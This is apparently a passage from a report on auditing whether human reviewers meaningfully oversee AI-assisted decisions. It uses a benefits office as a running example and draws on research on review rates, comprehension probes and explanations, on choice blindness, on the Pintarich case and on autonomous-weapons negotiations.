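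Research on public code suggests that human review varies more with how people use AI than with whether they use it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests to AI projects on GitHub. Pull requests with traces of AI use were typically less likely to get a review from a second person, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

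Code reviewers also increasingly use AI to form their own view. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. This undermines the before-and-after design, because a reviewer's first judgement is not their own if it comes from another AI. If both AIs miss the same flaw, the reviewer will appear to have confirmed the change independently. An office that uses the design should therefore record which tools reviewers had open when they gave their first answer.

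### Approving each step or stepping in

A person can oversee an agent by approving every step, or by watching it work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Douer and Meyer found that both arrangements can give the person the same share in the outcome. In their model, the person has the same information and the same power to stop the agent either way. The only difference is whether the action goes ahead if the person does nothing. The model ignores time, which matters a great deal here.

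Suppose the benefits office introduces an agent that takes 30 steps on each file, such as requesting documents, updating records and drafting the letter. A reviewer with 100 files would have to approve 3,000 steps in six hours, or one every 7.2 seconds. Most of the steps would be trivial, and the reviewer would soon be approving them without reading them. If reviewers could instead let the agent work and stop it when necessary, they could spend the six hours on the few steps that matter, but the agent could finish a harmful step before anyone noticed it.

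An interruption is better evidence of attention than an approval, because the reviewer has to notice something and act on it. But a lack of interruptions is weaker evidence than a series of approvals, which at least show that someone was present. Like override rates, interruption rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many serious mistakes the agent makes. A reviewer who stops the agent once a day may be catching all of them or one in ten.

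The office could settle the question for its own work by planting wrong steps under both arrangements. It should count how many of these steps reviewers stop before they take effect, how many reviewers notice too late, and how often reviewers interrupt the agent unnecessarily. Steps that the office cannot undo, or that affect a claimant immediately, such as suspending a payment, should require advance approval whatever the test shows.

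## Understanding: whether the reviewer knew what they were approving

To find out whether reviewers know what they are approving, an office has to ask them what the case documents contain and what follows from them under the rules. It also has to ask what drives the system's recommendations and when they tend to be wrong. As described earlier, reviewers are legally expected to understand both the case and the system.

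Knowledge of the case and knowledge of the system don't always go together. A caseworker with 20 years' experience may know a file thoroughly but not know that the system ignores handwritten letters, while a colleague who has just taken the supplier's training course may know about the letters but not have opened the file. An office can test knowledge of the case by interrupting a review with questions, and knowledge of the system by asking reviewers to predict what it will recommend.

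### Questions about the case

Aviation researchers use the term "situation awareness" for a person's grasp of what is going on around them. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) describes its three levels: perceiving the facts, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The usual objective test is a freeze probe called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). As *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) explains, researchers stop a flight simulation at a random moment, blank all the displays and ask the pilot about the situation. They then compare the answers with the true state of the simulation when it stopped.

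Suppose a benefits file contains a record of a missed appointment, a hospital letter excusing it, and a recommendation to refuse the claim. The office could ask the reviewer one question at each level.

| Level | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What reason, if any, does the file give for the missed appointment? | The claimant was in hospital that day |
| Comprehension | Does that reason count under the rules? | Yes, a hospital stay excuses the absence |
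| Projection | What happens to the claimant if this refusal goes out? | The payments stop, and the claimant has to appeal to get them back |

Unlike a pilot's situation, a file doesn't change while someone reads it, so the best time for the office to freeze the screen is just after the reviewer clicks "approve" and before the decision takes effect. The software would hide the file, ask the questions and then let the reviewer correct the decision, while keeping a record of the original one. Doing this for one file in 200 would give 120 probes a month, or ten per reviewer.

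Some questions are easy to answer without reading the file. The office can measure this by putting the same questions to people who have seen only the recommendation. Suppose the questions are multiple choice, and these people get 40% right by guessing and inference, while the reviewers get 55%. If reviewers who don't know an answer do as well as the comparison group, the share of answers they actually knew is

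(55% − 40%) ÷ (100% − 40%) = 25%

Freeze probes interrupt the work they measure, and the aviation review notes that they are hard to build into real operations. They also test memory, and a reviewer may have weighed the letter properly but forgotten its date a minute later. The office should therefore ask only about facts that matter to the decision, and it should vary the questions, or reviewers will learn to look up the three facts it usually asks about.

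A less disruptive method is to have reviewers record the main facts before they see the recommendation. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) compared participants' initial reading of the conditions with the AI's and treated agreement as a crude measure of shared awareness. The benefits office should instead compare the reviewer's answers with the file, because the reviewer and the system may both have misread the same document.

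Asking reviewers how well they understood a case is easier but gives much weaker evidence of understanding. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) describes the most popular self-rating method, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique. People rate their understanding (*U*), the demands on their attention (*D*) and the attention they had to give (*S*), and the score is *U* − (*D* − *S*). As with workload ratings, a reviewer who never opens the files may score well.

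### Predicting the system's recommendation

The office can test how well a reviewer knows the system by changing one fact in a past file and asking what the system would now recommend. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In *forward simulation*, a person predicts the system's output for a given case, while in *counterfactual simulation*, they have to change the case so that the output changes. For the second version, a benefits reviewer might have to name one change to the file that would turn a refusal into an approval, which is much the same thing a claimant needs to know to appeal.

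The office has to run the system on each changed file to find the right answer. About half of the changes should alter the recommendation, because otherwise a reviewer who always predicts "no change" will do well. With 40 such questions, anything from 14 to 26 right answers is consistent with guessing.

The choice of files also matters. If 95% of the system's recommendations are right, a reviewer who knows the benefit rules but nothing about the system can predict about 95% of its recommendations on ordinary files. Only files the system gets wrong can show whether the reviewer knows its weaknesses. The office could take 20 files the system is known to have got wrong, add 20 similar ones it got right, and ask reviewers which recommendations they expect to be wrong and why.

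This knowledge is useful in practice. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), workshop participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often checked every test individually, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience with other approaches, such as using what they knew about the AI's strengths and weaknesses to find points it had wrongly awarded. They also asked for more insight into how the AI reached its decisions.

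Even simple systems are hard to predict. Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested 340 people on two models, one that classified wines and one that classified mushrooms, each using only six attributes. Some participants saw the model's logic as a decision tree, and others as a set of numerical weights. In the mushroom task, people given the decision tree correctly predicted 78.7% of the model's answers when they could see the tree and 63.9% when it was hidden, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

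Counterfactual simulation was harder. On the wines, participants succeeded in changing the model's answer in 43.6% of attempts if they had learned the weights and 26.8% if they had learned the tree, although they had practised on 40 predictions with feedback. The researchers had also excluded 300 people who failed a simple comprehension check. A benefits system with dozens of inputs would probably be harder still to predict, so an office should not expect its reviewers to predict every recommendation. Expecting them to know the system's most common mistakes is more realistic.

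### Whether explanations improve understanding

Showing an explanation with each recommendation is the obvious way to help reviewers understand a system. People often report that this works, but they can rate their own understanding higher even if they learn nothing. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) collected such ratings from 128 people who looked at charts about AI predictions, and the ratings rose by an estimated 0.35 points when a language model explained the charts.

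*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this by giving some people explanations that contained no useful information. The 189 participants chose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start drawing Social Security, the public pension. All of them saw the right answers during ten practice cases. One group also received empty explanations, such as that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. Another group received useful ones, such as that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments.

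In ten further cases without help, participants with useful explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for those with empty explanations and 2.87 for those with none. Only the difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant on this measure. Yet the two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI. The same team had found a similar pattern with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). In a satisfaction survey, reviewers in the benefits office could therefore rate a useless explanation as highly as a useful one.

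Those participants were learning a task. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, also tested whether people could predict an AI's estimates. They had 236 people estimate house prices with different kinds of explanation or none. One kind gave ranges of values that would have changed the AI's estimate. People who saw these ranges estimated the true prices better than people without explanations while they could see the AI's estimate. When participants later had to predict the AI's estimates for new houses, no kind of explanation made a significant difference.

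Röber and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the ranges improved "model understanding", because they count accuracy about the true price as a measure of it. The prediction task is more relevant to an office that wants to know whether reviewers can anticipate the system. People who had seen the ranges could not predict the AI any better, yet they were more willing to let it decide when they had full information about a house.

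Two more papers measured both accuracy and confidence. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question and had them predict its answer to a related one, first without the model's explanation and then with it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles, first with an AI's answer and then with an explanation added. A separate experiment in that paper compared groups of 20 people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

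| Task | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a model's answers (Hong and Roth) | 61.4% | 63.4% | Rose from 3.21 to 4.38 |
| Visual puzzles (Cohen and colleagues) | 49.8% | 48.8% | Rose from 3.61 to 3.81 |
| LSAT questions (Cohen and colleagues) | 48.5% | 72.5% | No comparable figure |

The large improvement on the LSAT questions shows that explanations can help people make better decisions as well as reassure them. Participants who saw the AI's explanations did better than the AI alone, which was right on only 60% of these questions. One plausible reason is that readers can check an argument about a passage against the passage itself. Even so, participants with explanations corrected only 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for those without.

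Hong and Roth's participants also wrote down how they made their predictions. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but misled people when they contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. In the benefits office, a reviewer can check "no document excuses the absence on 4 March" against the file, but can't do the same with "overall eligibility is low".

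Explanations do not always raise confidence either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without explanations, and 5.78 and 5.70 with two kinds of explanation. Participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) welcomed explanations, but the explanations did not significantly change their confidence or how much advice they accepted. Because the effects vary so much, an office should run its own prediction test with and without the explanations it plans to use.

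It could also have reviewers rate their understanding before and after the test. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and others in which people given inadequate explanations lowered their ratings after being tested. A large drop among the benefits reviewers would suggest they had been relying on explanations they only thought they understood.

### Written reasons

Some offices may prefer to have reviewers explain in a sentence or two why they agree with a recommendation. A reason can be good evidence that the reviewer read the file if it mentions a relevant fact that the recommendation leaves out. A reason such as "I agree with the assessment" is no better evidence than a click. To check whether reasons are specific, the office could show a colleague one reason and five similar files, including the one it was written about, and see whether the colleague can pick the right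 file. If the reason is a stock phrase, the colleague would pick correctly only about one time in five.

But even a specific and sincere reason may not be why the reviewer made the decision. Experiments on "choice blindness" have demonstrated this. In the first, which Johansson and colleagues published in 2005, participants looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. They then explained their choice while looking at the photograph, but in three of the 15 rounds a card trick had swapped it for the face they had rejected. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and that some justified their choice with features only the wrong face had. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, the reasons people gave for choices they had not made did not differ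 significantly from their other reasons in qualities such as certainty and specificity.

The effect also occurs with more serious subjects. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed two of each participant's answers to a survey of moral opinions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and participants often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said.

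People's suggestibility has limits, though. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants corrected 61% of the changes made to witness answers. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) altered people's ratings of faces. Participants missed about 41% of the changes at first. But when they later learned that some ratings were false and tried to recall their own, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of cases.

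These experiments show that people can sincerely give a reason that played no part in their choice. The percentages do not carry over to benefits reviewers, because nobody secretly swaps their decisions. But a reviewer who approved a refusal without reading the file could open it a week later, find a good argument for the refusal and believe that this had been their reason all along. Reasons are therefore more informative if reviewers write them before they see the recommendation.

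Language models have also made written reasons weaker evidence that a reviewer has read the file. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) reports an experiment in which a January 2023 version of ChatGPT was made to justify each of its decisions. Hong and Roth had models justify answers the models had already given. A reviewer with such a tool could paste in the file and the recommendation and get a paragraph that mentions the hospital letter. The matching test would not catch this, because the paragraph would be specific to the file. The log of opened documents or a short, unannounced conversation about a case the reviewer has just closed might catch it.

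### A proposed scale for cognitive engagement

A reviewer may know the facts of a case without having thought about them. Researchers use the term "cognitive engagement" for the effort of analysing information, weighing options and questioning assumptions. Bodily measures such as EEG need equipment and expertise that most offices lack, so Fischer and Schraffenberger proposed developing a questionnaire in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* (2025).

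The sample statements are adapted from seven existing questionnaires, mostly from education and healthcare. People would say how much they agree, for example, that the system helped them compare options, or that they feel they make the final decision rather than merely follow the recommendation.

Developing a scale takes three phases: collecting possible statements, constructing and shortening the questionnaire, and testing whether it is reliable and measures what it should. Fischer and Schraffenberger's paper covers only the first. Their most relevant source, a 14-item questionnaire on reflective thinking with AI, had not been validated either. Their proposal therefore offers no score that an auditor could use as evidence of engagement.

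Validation would also have to account for reviewers who might report great confidence in decisions they had hardly considered. Fischer and Schraffenberger suggest balancing statements about confidence with others about reflection and alternatives. They also prefer statements about whether the system *helped* people think, which makes the scale better suited to comparing two screen designs than to judging a reviewer. Reviewers in an audit would also easily guess which answers the office hoped for.

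### Knowing something and using it

Passing a prediction test in March does not show that a reviewer understood what they approved in April. They may have approved files without reading them, or the supplier may have updated the system since the test. A freeze probe tests the reviewer much closer to the decision, but it still shows only what they knew when the screen went blank.

Combining freeze probes with planted errors shows how often reviewers approve a wrong recommendation despite knowing enough to reject it. Suppose the office freezes the screen after each of 100 planted errors, and after some ordinary files so that a freeze does not give the test away. Reviewers reject 15 of the errors and approve 85. In 60 of those 85 cases, they cannot name the document that contradicts the recommendation, so they probably did not read it or take it in. In the other 25, they can describe the hospital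 letter but approved the refusal anyway. The comprehension question will identify which of these reviewers did not know that a hospital stay excuses the absence. Any who answer it correctly knew everything they needed to reject the recommendation and did not use it.

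## Whether the decision was the reviewer's own: testing intent

A reviewer who can describe the hospital letter and still approves the refusal may have trusted the system over their own reading, or may just have wanted to clear the queue. The claimant is refused either way. Some laws require a person to have reached a conclusion, so the office can't rely on the detection rate alone, as it could if only outcomes mattered legally. An auditor also has to find out something about the reviewer's state of mind.

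### A letter nobody had decided to send

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia ruled on whether a tax official had made a decision by sending a computer-generated letter he had not read. Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, about A$335,000 of it interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. An official, Mr Celantano, discussed the debt with both men, then entered some figures into a template for bulk letters. The software produced a letter dated 8 December, which stated that the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, including estimated interest, by 30 January. Mr Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

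In May 2016 the tax office waived only a small part of the interest. Mr Pintarich argued that the office had already waived nearly all of it in 2014 and could not decide the matter again. All three appeal judges agreed that, on a natural reading, the letter accepted the lump sum in full settlement, but he lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision to waive interest requires a "mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was the outward expression, but Mr Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He had left that question for later, and wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much.

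Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that a decision usually involves a mental process, but thought this was becoming "an artefact of the past" as agencies automate their work. In his view, the court should have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. He compared Mr Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. That official cannot later disown the letter by saying it does not match what he was thinking.

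Kerr also cited a case in which two organisations had applied to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The local authority had refused one application by granting the other, whether or not anyone had thought about the refusal. The majority replied that the polo case raised a different legal issue. They acknowledged that their result might seem unfair to Mr Pintarich, but expected such mix-ups to be rare.

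A benefits reviewer who approves a refusal without reading it has arguably reached no conclusion about the claim either. Under the majority's test, a claimant might argue that nobody has refused the claim yet. But the same argument could hurt a claimant whose payment was approved by a reviewer who hadn't read the file. After the claimant had spent the money, the office might say it had never decided to pay. Kerr's approach would protect that claimant, but it would also treat the unread refusal as a real decision.

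The comparison isn't exact, because Mr Celantano meant to leave the question of interest open, while the reviewer means to close the case. A court might treat the reviewer's choice to rely on the recommendation as a conclusion. The majority also described the two requirements as a general statement that may not fit every legal issue. *Pintarich* is therefore authority for the view that a decision can require a mental process, but it gives little guidance on how much thought is enough. In *Carrascalao*, by contrast, nobody doubted that the minister had made a decision, and the dispute was whether he had considered the cases properly.

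### Judging an attack in advance

In armed conflict, whether an attack is lawful depends partly on what the attacker thought beforehand. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the parties to a conflict must distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Proportionality compares the civilian harm an attacker expects with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. An attack that happens to kill no civilians can therefore still be unlawful if the commander expected it to kill far too many. A commander using a targeting system that is right 95% of the time may never have weighed the expected harm of a particular attack, so the system's accuracy does not settle whether that attack was lawful.

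The judgement is harder to locate when a weapon selects its own targets. A News explains that the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. That person has to judge a range of possible attacks in advance. A benefits manager who approves a rule for refusing claims but never sees the claims is in a similar position. Because nobody would review individual refusals, an auditor would have to test whether the manager understood what the rule would do across the expected cases.

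Government experts have been drafting elements of an international instrument on such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. It lists several measures that states should take to achieve this:

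- a responsible chain of command, including an assessment of legal obligations by a human;
- limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
- safeguards against the system significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself.

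The draft also calls for training, understandable interfaces and steps to reduce automation bias. Most of these measures concern the conditions for good judgement, and an inspector could check them much as an auditor checks a benefits reviewer's authority, training and screen. The human legal assessment is different because someone has to make it, and the draft contains no method for telling a commander who did so from one who signed a form on which an assistant had already written "proportionate".

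The draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention in those tasks. It leaves out systems that only propose targets for people to approve, although their users have much more in common with benefits reviewers. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) gives the example of Lavender and The Gospel, which the Israeli army has reportedly used to help identify suspected targets in Gaza. It describes them as algorithmic support for targeting rather than autonomous weapons. It also reports campaigners' warning that operators may come to approve a system's recommendations automatically. A ban on autonomous weapons would not prevent that, because a person would still approve each attack.

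### What states have agreed

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but states disagree about what its references to human control mean. The *CCW Report* from Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows disarmament talks, explains that the chair had moved the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from the existing legal duties to the duties specific to autonomous weapons. That placement suggests an additional requirement. Turkey rejected this reading at the September session. According to a United Nations transcript, it said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control.

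The convention's review conference in Geneva did not resolve the disagreement. It ended early on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate for the experts to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", the conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

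The existing law of armed conflict, including the rules on proportionality, still applies to these weapons. But no treaty gives inspectors a definition of human judgement to test against, and the experts may still change the draft's wording. Even if the draft became binding, states would still have to agree on what evidence shows that a commander made a judgement.

### The triage experiment in full

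The pandemic experiment by Van den Bosch and colleagues comes closest to measuring meaningful human control directly. They divided control into three parts: feeling in control, getting the human-machine team to follow official guidelines, and getting it to act on one's own moral values. The third is nearest to intent because it concerns whether the decisions reflect what the person cares about.

Twenty-one people without medical training took part in February 2021. Each played a physician who had to send patients to intensive care, a hospital ward or treatment at home, with only three intensive care beds and six ward beds. Each of the four conditions had 16 patients. Participants first worked alone and then, in random order, under the three arrangements described earlier, in which an AI agent advised, took some of the patients or sorted them all.

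After the first round, participants stated whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who gets a scarce bed, and in which direction. The researchers built these answers into the decision-making agents. An agent scored a patient's symptoms from 1 to 3, then added or subtracted up to 1 point for fitness and the four social factors. A score of 3 or more meant intensive care, at least 2 meant the ward, and anything lower meant home. In the researchers' example, a participant prefers to give beds to patients who are older, female, married or in a caring profession. A single male librarian of 28 with moderate symptoms and low fitness then scores 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 and is sent home.

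| Measure | How the researchers obtained it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Felt control | Ratings after each round | No significant difference between conditions |
| Satisfaction with decisions | Participants looked back at 4 of the 16 patients | No significant difference |
| Compliance with guidelines | Comparison with one expert's judgement of each patient | 54% overall; highest when person and agent divided the patients |
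| Agreement with own values | Comparison with the participant's stated preferences | Close to zero in every condition |
| Moral load | Ratings of statements such as having to make choices one would be reluctant to make in real life | Lowest when the agent decided everything |

Compliance was the only one of the three proposed components that clearly distinguished between the designs, but it is doubtful that it measured control. Participants complied least when they worked alone, and their result did not differ significantly from that of the agent that sorted all the patients. If compliance indicated control, people would have had the least control when they made every decision themselves, with nobody else influencing them. Practice may explain part of the low solo result, because the solo round always came first. Advice can also improve decisions without giving a person more control over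 them.

Low compliance can result from deliberate control. Some participants seem to have sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to save an intensive care bed for someone worse. The expert, an experienced ambulance nurse, had judged each patient separately, without considering how many beds were free. A participant who broke the guideline on purpose therefore got the same mark as one who had misunderstood it. The researchers could not tell whether participants used this strategy, or whether it worked.

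The values measure failed. The agent that sorted every patient used the participant's stated preferences, and the measure compared its decisions with those same preferences, yet its average score was −0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that a few direct questions did not make participants think deeply enough about their values. That may be true, but it does not explain this score, because shallow answers would have equally affected the agent's decisions and the preferences they were compared with.

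A more likely cause is that the scoring did not take symptoms into account. If a participant favoured married patients, sending one to intensive care scored +1, to the ward 0 and home −1. So when the agent sensibly sent home a married patient with mild symptoms, the decision counted against the participant's values. The paired files described earlier would be a better test of whether reviewers act on a particular value.

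The paper's abstract is more positive than these results justify. It states that participants who received advice or divided the patients with an agent "felt more engaged" and "were able to exercise more control" than those whose agent decided everything. Some evidence supports the claim about engagement, since participants liked the fully automated round least and several told the experimenter that they felt less involved in it. But their ratings of their own control did not differ significantly. The claim about control mainly describes how the researchers designed the arrangements, because participants could not intervene once the third agent had started. The abstract also recommends all three components as a practical approach, although the researchers concede in the paper that the moral measure was not sensitive enough.

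The felt-control ratings also had problems. Participants reported a good overview and little time pressure, but many told the experimenter they found the task difficult, and some worried about whether they had done the right thing. One question asked whether their decisions had distributed care well, and people could answer it positively even if they felt the agent was in charge. With only 21 participants, the experiment might also have missed a real difference.

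Moral load may be the most useful result for a study of intent. People felt less burdened when the agent made the decisions, which would make sense if they no longer regarded the decisions as their own. But the rating alone would not prove whether a benefits reviewer had actually decided a claim. Someone who has refused claims for 20 years may feel little burden even after careful thought, and someone who approves everything unread may feel guilty.

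### Other ways to measure ownership

Another approach measures whether the system responds to the person. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, call this responsivity and link it to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition. They know of no instrument for measuring it, so they are developing one with support from the US Department of Defense. They grouped 15 known problems in working with machines into five criteria, including whether the machine detects when a person misses a signal and whether it prioritizes shared goals over local ones.

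Chiou and Lee have found support for the criteria in earlier research but still have to turn them into a questionnaire and test it on people. A validated questionnaire could help an office choose a system, but it would not show whether a reviewer had decided a particular claim, because it rates the system, and a reviewer can use a highly responsive system without giving it any input.

Psychologists also study the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something, with a measure called *intentional binding*. In a typical experiment, a person presses a key and hears a tone a fraction of a second later, then estimates when each event happened or how long the gap was. People tend to perceive the gap as shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when their finger was moved for them. Researchers can compare the size of this effect in different conditions without asking people how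 much control they felt.

The meaning of intentional binding is disputed because the gap between two events can also seem shorter when people believe that one caused the other, even if they intended neither. The effect may therefore reflect beliefs about causes more than a feeling of agency. In any case, it is a poor test for the benefits office, because a reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading the file presses the button just as voluntarily as one who has studied it for ten minutes. At best, intentional binding would show that both reviewers felt they had caused the click, which is not in doubt.

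### Three reviewers with the same log

Suppose three reviewers in the benefits office each open every document in a file and approve a correct refusal after four minutes, so the log contains the same entry for all three. The first read the file and agreed with the recommendation. The second saw that the file was complicated and deferred to the system because it is usually right. The third did not care about the answer and spent most of the time thinking about something else.

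More entries of this kind do not help tell the three reviewers apart, because all three would approve nearly every correct recommendation. An observation that is equally probable under two explanations cannot change their relative likelihood.

Planted errors can separate the first reviewer from the other two. Assume, for the sake of illustration, that a reviewer who weighs the file misses 30% of planted errors, while one who defers and one who doesn't care each miss 90%. Before the test, the office considers all three explanations equally likely. If a reviewer then misses five planted errors in a row, the probabilities of that result under the three explanations are

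weighs the file: 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002

defers to the system: 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

does not care: 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Dividing each figure by the sum of all three gives the new probabilities. The first explanation falls from 33% to about 0.2%, while the other two rise to almost 50% each. Fifty more planted errors would leave those two equally likely, because both explanations predict the same misses. The calculation also leaves out a reviewer who tries hard but does not know the rules, so the office should not treat the 0.2% as a finding about a real person.

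To distinguish deference from indifference, the office needs a situation in which they would lead to different behaviour. It could warn reviewers that the system often overlooks foreign medical certificates, then see whether they open those certificates more often. The warning gives a reviewer who deferred because the system seemed reliable a reason to check, but gives no new reason to one who doesn't care about the answer. If the deferential reviewer would open a certificate in 80% of cases and the indifferent one in 20%, seeing a reviewer open one would multiply the odds of deference, relative to indifference, by four. But an indifferent reviewer may also open the certificate for fear that a manager is checking, so the test shows whether the warning changed the reviewer's behaviour but leaves the motive a guess.

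Many audits don't need to guess whether a reviewer deferred to the system or was indifferent. California's definition of human involvement requires a reviewer to analyse the output and other relevant information, and a reviewer who doesn't do this falls short of it in either case. The difference matters more for the remedy. Better information about the system's mistakes may help a reviewer who trusts it too much, but probably won't help one who doesn't care. The difference also matters for blame, since a reviewer whose managers praised the system's accuracy has a better excuse for deferring.

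Intent is hardest to test when a reviewer thinks carefully but has a bad motive. Suppose a reviewer dislikes foreign claimants and welcomes every recommendation to refuse them. If the reviewer reads the file, understands the rules and correctly refuses a claim, then review time, detection rate and a test of understanding could all look excellent. Paired files that differ only in the claimant's apparent origin might reveal a pattern over many claims, but they cannot show what motivated a particular refusal.

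### Inferring intent from conduct

A lawyer might reply that none of this is unique to AI. Courts cannot observe intent directly, so they routinely infer whether a person intended to kill, deceive or make a contract from what the person did and the circumstances at the time. An auditor should not need more certainty about a benefits reviewer's intent than a court needs about a defendant's.

*Pintarich* shows how such an inference works. The trial judge accepted Mr Celantano's testimony that he had made no decision about the interest, and other evidence supported it. Mr Celantano's note from the time recorded that Mr Pintarich should pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. The note was particularly valuable because, by the trial, Mr Celantano no longer remembered their conversation. He had added a comment to the file on a Friday, and the letter went out the following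 Monday. The judge thought it unlikely that Mr Celantano had decided the application over the weekend. His later conduct was also inconsistent with having decided it.

The reply is right that uncertainty about a person's mind is no reason to give up on testing intent. It also gives auditors a sensible standard, which is to look for the most probable explanation of all the evidence. If a reviewer had four seconds for a long file and never opened it, an auditor can conclude without any theory of mind that the reviewer didn't weigh its contents.

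Inferring intention from conduct is most reliable when the conduct would be odd without that intention. A person who forges a signature on a cheque probably means to deceive someone, because there are few innocent reasons to do it. Careful, deferential and indifferent reviewers all approve recommendations, so a reviewer's intention can't be inferred from an approval.

Courts also usually examine one decision in depth. They can hear the person testify, compare that account with notes and emails, and let the other side challenge it. An office that closes 24,000 files a month cannot do this for each one. It can find out how its reviewers usually behave and use that to guess what happened with a single file, but the guess may be wrong. If 80% of long, complete reviews involve real consideration, a claimant whose file had such a review could still be among the other 20%.

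Legal presumptions can hide this gap. The majority in *Pintarich* noted that someone who says a decision letter did not reflect a real conclusion would usually need evidence. That is reasonable for a court, since government could hardly function if every letter were open to doubt. But an auditor who adopted the same presumption would be assuming what the audit is supposed to investigate.

The office can at least keep better evidence in case someone later disputes a decision. Mr Celantano's note was useful because he wrote it at the time, for his own work, and recorded a specific open question. A benefits reviewer could do the same by noting what was uncertain and how they settled it, for example "letter gives no discharge date, rang the ward, still an inpatient on 4 March". The office could check that note against the ward's records and the telephone log, which it cannot do with a ticked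 box confirming that the reviewer considered everything.

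## Combining the measures in an audit

A careful note about one claim helps if someone disputes that claim, but an auditor has to reach a view on 24,000 files a month. Financial auditors have the same problem with a company's payments, and they ask separately whether a safeguard is well designed and whether it operates in practice. Suppose a company requires two managers to sign every payment above £10,000. The design is sound if the second manager sees the invoice and can refuse to sign. To find out whether the rule operates in practice, the auditor samples the year's payments and looks for both signatures and some evidence that the second manager checked the invoice.

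A Mondaq article on governance applies this distinction to AI. A policy that "AI generated outputs shall be subject to human review" only states a control. Whether the control works depends on the reviewer's time, information, training and freedom to disagree, and records are needed to show that it worked. The records are not themselves the control, since a thoroughly documented process can still be ineffective.

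A badly designed review cannot operate well, however hard the reviewers try. The auditor should therefore start with the design, which also takes less work to examine than how the review operates.

### The order of work

| Step | Finding that ends the inquiry | Finding that leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm authority and information | Reviewers cannot change the outcome, cannot see the file, or see it only after the decision takes effect | Written powers, a working override button and access to the file |
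| 2. Compute capacity | A proper review of every file needs more time than the office provides | Enough time for every file |
| 3. Read review times and overrides together | Reviewers close most files faster than anyone could read what the decision requires | Plausible review times, at any override rate |
| 4. Test detection | Reviewers approve most of the planted errors that careful colleagues catch | A high detection rate for the errors tested |
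| 5. Probe understanding | Reviewers cannot say what is in most of the files they have just approved | Reviewers know the facts and the rules |
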